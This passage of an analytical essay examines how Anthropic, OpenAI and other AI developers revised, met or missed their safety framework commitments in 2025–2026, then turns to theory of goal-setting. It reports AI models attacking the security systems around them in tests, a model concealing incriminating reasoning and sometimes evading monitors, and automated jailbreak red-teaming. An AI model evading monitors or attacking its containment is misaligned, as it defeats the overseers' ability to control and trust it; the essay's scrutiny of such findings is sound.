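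Anthropic's example for the third premise doesn't quite fit. The security standard it turned into a recommendation is roughly SL4, one level below SL5, which RAND thinks is impossible. SL4 may well take too long or cost too much to implement for a company racing against others, but that doesn't follow from SL5 being impossible.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Whether a lone pause would help or harm depends on how far behind the competitors are and on whether some would also pause, and outsiders know little about either. The old exception also covered much the same situation, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when needed.

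### A defence, a mixed verdict and a complaint

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a long post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepts that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming.

Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged it from recognising danger. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company might have to build enormously expensive safeguards or stop, so they had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. This argument is plausible, and it resembles the experiment in which the threat of bankruptcy seemed to make students lower their targets. But it is an unusual defence for a company to offer, because it implies that the company's earlier judgements about thresholds may have been biased.

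Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it said would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They prefer the third option and especially value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

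They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny that it won't attract by disclosing high risk in a Risk Report. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their own without adding any transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models.

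Other readers had understood the pause as binding. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let its promise look firmer than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Some critics argue that the promise really was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Version 2.2 gives them some support, since its executive summary stated the commitment without qualification and the exception was in a footnote.

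Anthropic probably benefited from that impression while it lasted. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, though he does not mention the pause. A firm promise with a little-known exception can attract staff and goodwill for years before the company has to choose between the promise and the exception.

### Later versions and the AI research threshold

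Anthropic has published four more versions of the policy since February 2026. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Reworded the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
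| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewrote the AI research threshold; let fewer employees read the full Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose redactions |

The Trust is supposed to represent Anthropic's public mission within its governance, so version 3.2 strengthened a forum that could question the company. The other changes are harder to classify. For example, the February threshold for weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 raised the required capability to replacing one of a few hundred leading specialists, but lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

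The AI research threshold matters most, because it is meant to identify when AI systems start speeding up their own development. In February it referred to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

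Version 3.4 added a further condition. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose the effective computing power behind AI models used to grow ninefold a year. This year it would have grown only threefold without AI tools, but with them it grows ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would otherwise have taken two years. But overall progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Meeting it would take growth of about 81-fold in a year.

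Anthropic's reason is coherent. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown, progress may continue steadily instead of accelerating. But both revisions made the threshold harder to reach while the company's researchers were relying more and more on AI, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to the policy since the first report, including the new thresholds for weapons and AI research. It assessed models as they stood on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, so it applied the newly rewritten test. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers that had lasted eleven months before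 it noticed. The disclosure was uncomfortable because Anthropic had promised to maintain those safeguards, so it is some evidence that the reports are not just advertising.

The public report put the acceleration of AI research at less than a factor of two, so by its estimate the threshold was not met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the first Risk Report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. This time METR read an unredacted version of the new report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

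*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that level, whether the threshold was crossed depends on how it is defined. If Anthropic had chosen a baseline 2% lower, the same data would have given a factor of 2.01. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

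Anthropic decided in November that the threshold had been met, and disclosed this on 10 November in an amended filing for its share offering. It based the decision on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. In the report on its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that that model had not met the threshold, though it was unsure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused the company of gaslighting its readers on the subject.

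Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### Whether revising an untriggered commitment is a miss

Anthropic changed several of its if-then commitments shortly before their conditions might have been met.

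| Original commitment | Revised | How close the condition was |
|---|---|---|
| Define tests for ASL-4 before developing ASL-3 models | 31 March 2025 | First ASL-3 release on 22 May 2025 |
| Protect ASL-3 weights from all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | 14 May 2025 | Standard applied from 22 May 2025 |
| Produce an affirmative case if a model can replace an entry-level researcher | 24 February 2026 | Hard to rule out, by Anthropic's account, on 10 February 2026 |
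| Have security against theft by states if AI dramatically accelerates AI research | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic judged a similar threshold met by 10 November 2026 |

None of these revisions is a miss as defined earlier, because Anthropic had not violated its policy as it stood at the time. Treating every such revision as a failure would also be unreasonable, because a company that discovers a mistake in a threshold should correct it before the threshold matters.

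But a promise about future conduct is valuable mainly because it limits what the company can do when the promise becomes hard to keep. A promise that Anthropic can rewrite at that point provides little protection, even if the company never breaks it. An outsider can measure how much protection a rewrite removed by applying the re-scoring test forwards, judging later events by the old text.

By that standard, Anthropic would probably have missed the first commitment, since it released an ASL-3 model while ASL-4 remained largely undefined. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the second, because that would require testing its defences against its own staff. The result for the third would depend on whether its current models can do everything an entry-level researcher does, which Anthropic no longer has to determine.

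The fourth is the most important and the least certain. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have security against theft by states, or to pause, once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to a list of safety projects once the threshold is reached, and only recommends security at roughly SL4 to the industry. However, the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November decision concerned models Anthropic had yet to build. Anthropic might also have used the exception for competitors. The rewrite may therefore have released Anthropic from a duty to pause within nine months, but the public record is not enough to tell.

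Version 3.0 was an open withdrawal. Anthropic published a long explanation, and critics could respond within days. Anthropic came closer to quiet abandonment when it ended its promise about ASL-4 and recorded the change only in the changelog.

### The Roadmap's change log

With the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic returned to targets with dates, which it can miss by not finishing on time. The company promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". By 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) had recorded 12 changes to the Roadmap. The table classifies each change by comparing it with the original wording, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves.

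| Date | Entry | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Started two "moonshot" security projects, due 1 April | Met |
| 2 April | Finished an internal report on data retention, due 1 April | Met |
| 5 May | Decided not to set a further goal on data retention | Met as worded, and no dated goal left |
| 5 May | Moved the first phase of one moonshot project from 15 May to 30 September | Deadline extension |
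| 8 July | Counted its Advanced AI Framework as the promised policy proposals, due 1 July | Met, by its own judgement |
| 10 July | Reworded the trigger for publishing changes to Claude's constitution | Redefinition |
| 29 July | Changed a mistaken "September 15" to "September 30" | Correction |
| 19 October | Reported both moonshot projects "broadly" achieved, due 30 September | Mostly met |
| 19 October | Added data centre and platform security to a goal for July 2027 | Redefinition, more demanding |
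| 19 October | Completed a goal on testing its own safeguards, due 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| 19 October | Retired its alignment goal, due 1 October | Partial miss, then open withdrawal |
| 19 October | Set two new policy goals, due 15 December and 15 January | New targets |

One moonshot project explores how Anthropic's staff could work under extreme security, for instance on computer networks cut off from the outside world. In April the company promised a list of what this would require, with cost and time estimates, by 15 May. Ten days before that date, it postponed the deadline by 138 days. It had set the old deadline only 33 days earlier, so the slippage was 4.2 (138 divided by 33), higher than for any of the polio or chemical weapons extensions.

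The ratio exaggerates the problem, because it covers a single extension over a very short period, and Anthropic reports finishing by the new date. Anthropic said it extended the deadline because it had moved staff to a broader security goal that it expected to do more good, and because it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The first reason is a choice of priorities, which the pledge about ambition allows. But a company can nearly always describe a lack of staff as a choice of priorities, so the pledge excludes very little unless Anthropic also reports how many people it assigned to each goal.

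In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and an inventory but had not focused on the physical security controls in the project's original description. It also renamed the other project from "provable inference", which means proving that an output came from a particular set of weights, to "inference verification", which covers more methods. The new name did not make the goal easier after the fact, because the company had built the prototype it promised.

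Claude's constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company originally promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Since July, the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text.

Suppose Anthropic rewrites the constitution on 1 January and deploys a model trained on it on 1 June. Read plainly, the old rule required publication by 1 April, while the new one allows until 30 August. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the word "relevant" did allow that reading. There is also a good argument for the change, since a draft that has shaped no deployed model affects nobody. But the public can now use a model for up to three months before being able to read the principles it was trained on.

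The constitution rule was part of a larger alignment goal, now retired, to check systematically that training keeps Claude in line with the constitution. The goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic says it did most of this work, assessing its models' behaviour against the constitution with the help of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Anthropic fell short on two promises. It had promised to "thoroughly red-team" (try hard to break) its arguments that its models are safe, but it reports doing so less extensively than it intended. It had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Stopping was sensible if the check can detect such conflicts, but finding nothing new doesn't show that it can.

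Anthropic announced all this on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, and marked the goal "retired". It was candid about what it had left undone, but it set no replacement goal. The Roadmap now has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. The company says it is still considering which goals would be most useful.

Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it promised to develop an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. The test used eight questions from its bounty programme on three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while people took weeks or months.

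This is the best evidence in the log that a public goal can produce real work. The comparison is still a little narrower than the promise, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. Beating the best single answer to each question is also not quite the same as finding everything hundreds of people would find together. Anthropic judged that it had passed, and it has not yet published its planned detailed account.

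Seven of the dated goals have come due or were finished early. Anthropic marks six as completed, one as retired and none as missed. A stricter grader would count the alignment goal as a partial miss and note that one of the six had its deadline moved, but the record is still respectable for eight months. Williams and Freund's complaint that the company is "grading its own homework" nevertheless applies to every goal in the table, because Anthropic sets the goals, chooses the tests, decides what counts as "broadly" achieved and redacts the public version. Its staff, its board and the Trust can read the full text, so the people best placed to challenge a grade are inside the company.

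One of the new goals is for Anthropic to either publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January or explain by then why it decided not to. Anthropic can hardly miss this goal, because either action would meet it.

The Risk Reports have a slightly stronger external check. The policy requires an outside review only if a report contains significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. The Trust can also request one, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the sections on AI research anyway, by agreement with Anthropic, and published its disagreement. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Whether it must have a full outside review may depend on whether Anthropic ties its November decision to a particular model.

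### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, 20 days after the filing about the threshold, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

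The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down. Anthropic slowed down even though no rule required it to, with few rivals ahead of it and a lot of money at stake. The delay also weakens the fourth premise of the company's argument, at least for short delays, because Anthropic evidently did not think that stopping alone for six weeks would make the world less safe.

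But the delay doesn't restore the old commitment. Under version 2.2, a pause would have lasted until the required safeguards were in place. The new delay has only a minimum length, so Anthropic could resume in January regardless of what its teams had achieved by then. The pause in releases is closer to the old commitment, since it is supposed to last until the company's misuse filters improve, but Anthropic decides when they have improved enough.

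Amodei presents these steps as voluntary demonstrations of the laws he would like to see. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it includes no test and depends on what the company's own leaders believe. A competitor, regulator or employee who thought the condition had been met could cite nothing in the policy to support that claim.

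## How OpenAI and other AI developers revised their frameworks

OpenAI's safety framework includes a written test for when the company must stop developing a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra met that test. The company had already rewritten the framework once, in April 2025, and it announced another revision less than two weeks after its finding about Astra.

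### From "medium" to "sufficiently minimize"

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It planned to score each model low, medium, high or critical on each danger, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or below, and develop it further only if they were high or below.

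The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels. A model now counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

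OpenAI's old framework ruled out releasing any model that scored above medium risk with its safeguards in place. The new framework labels a model by its risk without safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), which reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models. Suppose a model knows enough to help a biology student make a known weapon, but refuses to. Under the old rules, its score might fall from high to medium once OpenAI trained it to refuse, and OpenAI could release it. Under the new rules, the model stays High, but OpenAI can still release it if the refusals are reliable enough.

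OpenAI made a bigger change to how it judges safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards in place. A model that declined every test question would get a low score for dangerous abilities, even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Instead, it lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, and tests how well the safeguard works.

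This is a better way to gather evidence, but OpenAI dropped the pass mark along with the old test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed outside comparison of the two versions, criticizes the phrase "sufficiently minimize" as almost meaningless because it would fit any dangerous ability.

OpenAI also changed several other requirements, in both directions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
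|---|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability (first of two tests) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects | Does so in many well-protected critical systems | Tighter |
| Misaligned models used inside the company | One sentence, covering only critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability | Tighter |
| High biological or chemical ability | Helps an expert create a new threat, or a novice create any threat | Helps a novice create a known threat | Looser |
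| Critical ability in AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Looser |
| Outside audits of test results | Independent auditors will check them | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks its release warrants it | Looser |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Looser |
| Conduct of rivals | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under set conditions | Looser |

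OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as bringing "stronger requirements". That description is fair for hacking and misaligned models, but not for biological weapons. A model that helped an expert create a new but only moderately dangerous pathogen would have been rated high under the 2023 framework. Under the new definitions, it would be neither High, which covers known threats, nor Critical, which covers highly dangerous new ones.

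According to the outside comparison, OpenAI had ignored its promises of independent audits and of tests on versions of its models that it had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, for a particular misuse. If that is right, OpenAI missed two commitments and then weakened them, much as Anthropic did with its three-month testing interval. In the new framework's change log, OpenAI says that it gave less priority to its yearly safety drills, but it doesn't mention the audits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the weaker rule on fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the framework at all.

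### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It stopped tracking persuasion because it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would address the risks of persuasion through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse after release.

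Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, since it is vague and hard to test before release. The outside comparison also supports this change, though it criticises much of the new framework.

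OpenAI's argument works better for the lower levels of persuasion than for the highest. A model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths. But OpenAI's old critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that someone could use such a model to control countries and extract secrets. That harm seems severe enough to meet the new criteria. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not "get OpenAI off the hook".

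The timing also gave reason for suspicion, because in 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o and o1 medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework describes how the company's practices fit new legal requirements and lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the April 2025 version of that framework has no persuasion threshold that could stop a release.

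### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

The clause about rivals applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
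- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in response to the new framework that a race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that nothing the company promised about safety was "carved in stone". The outside comparison instead calls the clause good. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but thinks a promise to announce the change is better than none and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards are inadequate.

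Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at serious misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. The third condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51%. The first condition might not prevent this, because OpenAI could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway. If several developers reasoned this way, each could truthfully say that it had added little risk. But together they would have made the problem much harder to fix, because persuading the first rival to strengthen its safeguards would still leave the other models weakly protected.

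In OpenAI's favour, the clause requires it to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the rival improved its safeguards to 90%, OpenAI would have to exceed 90%. OpenAI must also announce the change, which makes the withdrawal public. When OpenAI released Astra, it said that the model met the ordinary standard, so it did not rely on this clause.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

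By then, OpenAI's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the breach, but on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

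On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the company as already rewriting it.

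OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI set several conditions for releasing it:

- Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first. People working on defence would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.
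- The model would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.
- Automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop work that looked unauthorised.

The 2025 change to the hacking threshold may have affected whether Astra met it. OpenAI describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the new wording. The old wording required a model to do so across all software projects. Astra might not have met that test, but it could still have met the second test for Critical ability, which OpenAI left unchanged.

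OpenAI published some evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI has others behind it. The company did not say what percentage would have been too low for release. Another test measured whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

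On 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a release date for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later and published the detailed evidence at the same time, so outsiders without special access could not question it beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), part of that evidence, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its main safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

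### Whether OpenAI followed its own rules

OpenAI's two frameworks contain four rules that bear on a model like Astra. The table compares them with what the company did.

| Rule | Version | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | 2025 | Designated Astra as Critical while still promising an update | Missed |
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified the safeguards it needs | 2025 | Paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls | Outsiders cannot tell |
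| Release the model only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | 2025 | Judged that they did | Met, by its own judgement |
| Release the model only if it scores medium or below with safeguards | 2023 | No longer gives such scores | Outsiders cannot tell |

OpenAI most clearly missed the first rule, although it had worded it as an expectation rather than a promise. The aim was for the company to write the rules for its most dangerous models before it had one to release. Anthropic similarly promised to define each safety level in advance and also failed to do so in time.

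It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the second rule. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only with the designation on 1 September, when its new safeguards were already in place, or that it had specified the safeguards internally in August. But *Path to Astra* describes what OpenAI did for one model and does not set out a general standard that the next model could fail. A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI never specified a Critical standard and should have stopped.

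OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was sure that Astra was Critical. The delays were expensive, and the company estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. A framework that existed only for show would not have led to such delays and monitoring, though the Hugging Face incident may have done more to prompt them than the framework's text did.

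The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared yet. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its news page, *Safety*, shows no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is an overview of OpenAI's safeguards. Once a new version is out, outsiders can use Astra for the re-scoring test. If the new definition of Critical would exclude Astra, OpenAI has loosened it. If the new version includes a general standard for Critical safeguards, outsiders can also check whether Astra's safeguards would have met it.

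### The dispute over the preparedness team

While OpenAI was assessing Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI closed the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team was left with an overview of all the risks.

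OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, added this reply and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

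Both sides agree that separate people lead the work on each subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. That matters less than who brings their findings together. In 2023 OpenAI gave that job to its preparedness team, which was to send the company's leaders and board a monthly report on all the risks. The 2025 version of the framework gives it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint. That version mentions neither the preparedness team nor the monthly report, so the reorganisation broke no rule then in force. Outsiders had some reason to be suspicious because OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but they cannot tell from an organisation chart whether the assessments got worse.

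### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, developers agreed in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the next major AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty have published such policies. The other eight, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, have not. The governments set no penalty for breaking the promise, so a company that missed the date risked little more than bad publicity.

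The deadline still seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released their documents in the week before the summit or on the day it opened. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would replace within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, more than three months late. A publication deadline does little to make a document's contents demanding when the company writes them itself.

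### What other developers promised

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can also rewrite their frameworks on their own. But the versions they published in 2025 differed in what each company was allowed to change in response to a rival's conduct, and in what each promised to disclose.

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not have to announce that it was using it or stay safer than the rival. Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, but it made no equivalent promise to the public. OpenAI goes further by promising to publish test results and the reasons for each major release, with redactions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation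 to its framework in September 2025, moving in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion.

Meta built a comparison with rivals into its risk threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model counted as critical only if it would *uniquely* make a catastrophe possible, and Meta promised to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would arguably no longer be unique. Meta could then proceed without changing its framework or invoking an exception, so no announcement would alert outsiders.

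xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits, which the others mostly avoided. For example, its models had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a public test of honesty under pressure. Researchers with access to a model can run that test themselves, which they cannot do with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

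## When changing a missed target is justified

Outsiders can often establish what an institution changed and when, but they can't judge whether the change was right without a view of what targets are for.

### What makes a goal worth having

Theories of decision-making usually take people's goals as given and ask how best to achieve them. Two Swedish philosophers, Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson, in *When is a goal rational?* (2005), asked instead what properties a goal needs if the people who set it want to achieve it. They call a successful goal *achievement-inducing*, which means that setting it helps to bring it about. Such a goal meets four criteria to a reasonable degree:

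- It is *precise*, so people know what they are aiming at.
- It is *evaluable*, so they can tell how close they are.
- It is *approachable*, so they can get closer to it.
- It is *motivating*, so they want to.

People can move closer to a goal that they can't fully achieve. *Rational policy goals* (Rosencrantz, 2006) gives the examples of liberty and justice, which people work towards without expecting to achieve them completely. The paper's main case is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997 with the goal that eventually nobody would be killed or seriously injured on Sweden's roads. The goal is precise about direction and level, but it has no date and gives no way to weigh deaths against injuries. By 2005 deaths had fallen and serious injuries had not, so nobody could say how much closer Sweden had come.

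The criteria can conflict, especially when a goal is out of reach. Zero deaths is an inspiring aim, but it doesn't help an engineer with a fixed budget choose which junction to rebuild this year. A limit of 270 deaths is more useful for that, but few people would campaign for it. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that specific, difficult goals improve performance when people are able and committed. But if the gap between goal and performance grows too large, people may stop trying to close it.

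One solution is to set goals at two levels. *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009, who earlier published as Edvardsson) recommends supporting a visionary goal with precise sub-goals. The sub-goals must be relevant to the main goal. In one of the paper's examples, a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes tries to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves. It raises the percentage without solving any more crimes, by striking cases off its list if they are still unsolved after three weeks.

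Sweden added an interim target to Vision Zero: cutting annual road deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007. A year before the deadline, Rosencrantz warned that Sweden could replace a missed interim target with a weaker one without contradicting Vision Zero. Sweden missed the target, with 471 deaths in 2007, and parliament then set a limit of 220 for 2020. The new number was lower, but it required deaths to fall by only 5.7% a year instead of 6.7%. Road safety still improved after the revision, even allowing for two factors that lowered the 2020 count of 204 deaths: the pandemic reduced traffic that year, and Sweden had stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010.

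Setting targets at two levels does not always work well. *National environmental objectives in Sweden* (2016) argues that the country's environmental policy, which mixes scientific targets with utopian ones, "inherits the weaknesses of both and the strengths of neither". The goals were too vague for the government to impose and too rigid to encourage local initiative.

### The case for a strategic retreat

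The argument for revising a missed target is that the institution cannot meet it, that an unattainable target misdirects effort, and that a revised one would do more good.

In *Strategic Retreat on Objectives* (2018), a chapter first published in 1979, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this kind of revision a "strategic retreat". In the 1960s, American government agencies took on objectives that depended on changing people's behaviour, such as rehabilitating criminals. When evaluations showed little success, the agencies moved towards objectives they could control more directly. Wildavsky saw this partly as learning from failure.

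The chapter, in Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018), has a section titled "Retreat or Rout?" An army in strategic retreat gives up ground it cannot hold so that it can fight better elsewhere, while an army in a rout simply flees. The three premises are a way to tell which an institution is doing.

An institution that says it "cannot" meet a target may mean several things, and they justify different changes. The table applies them to the railway's promise of no more than five deaths a year.

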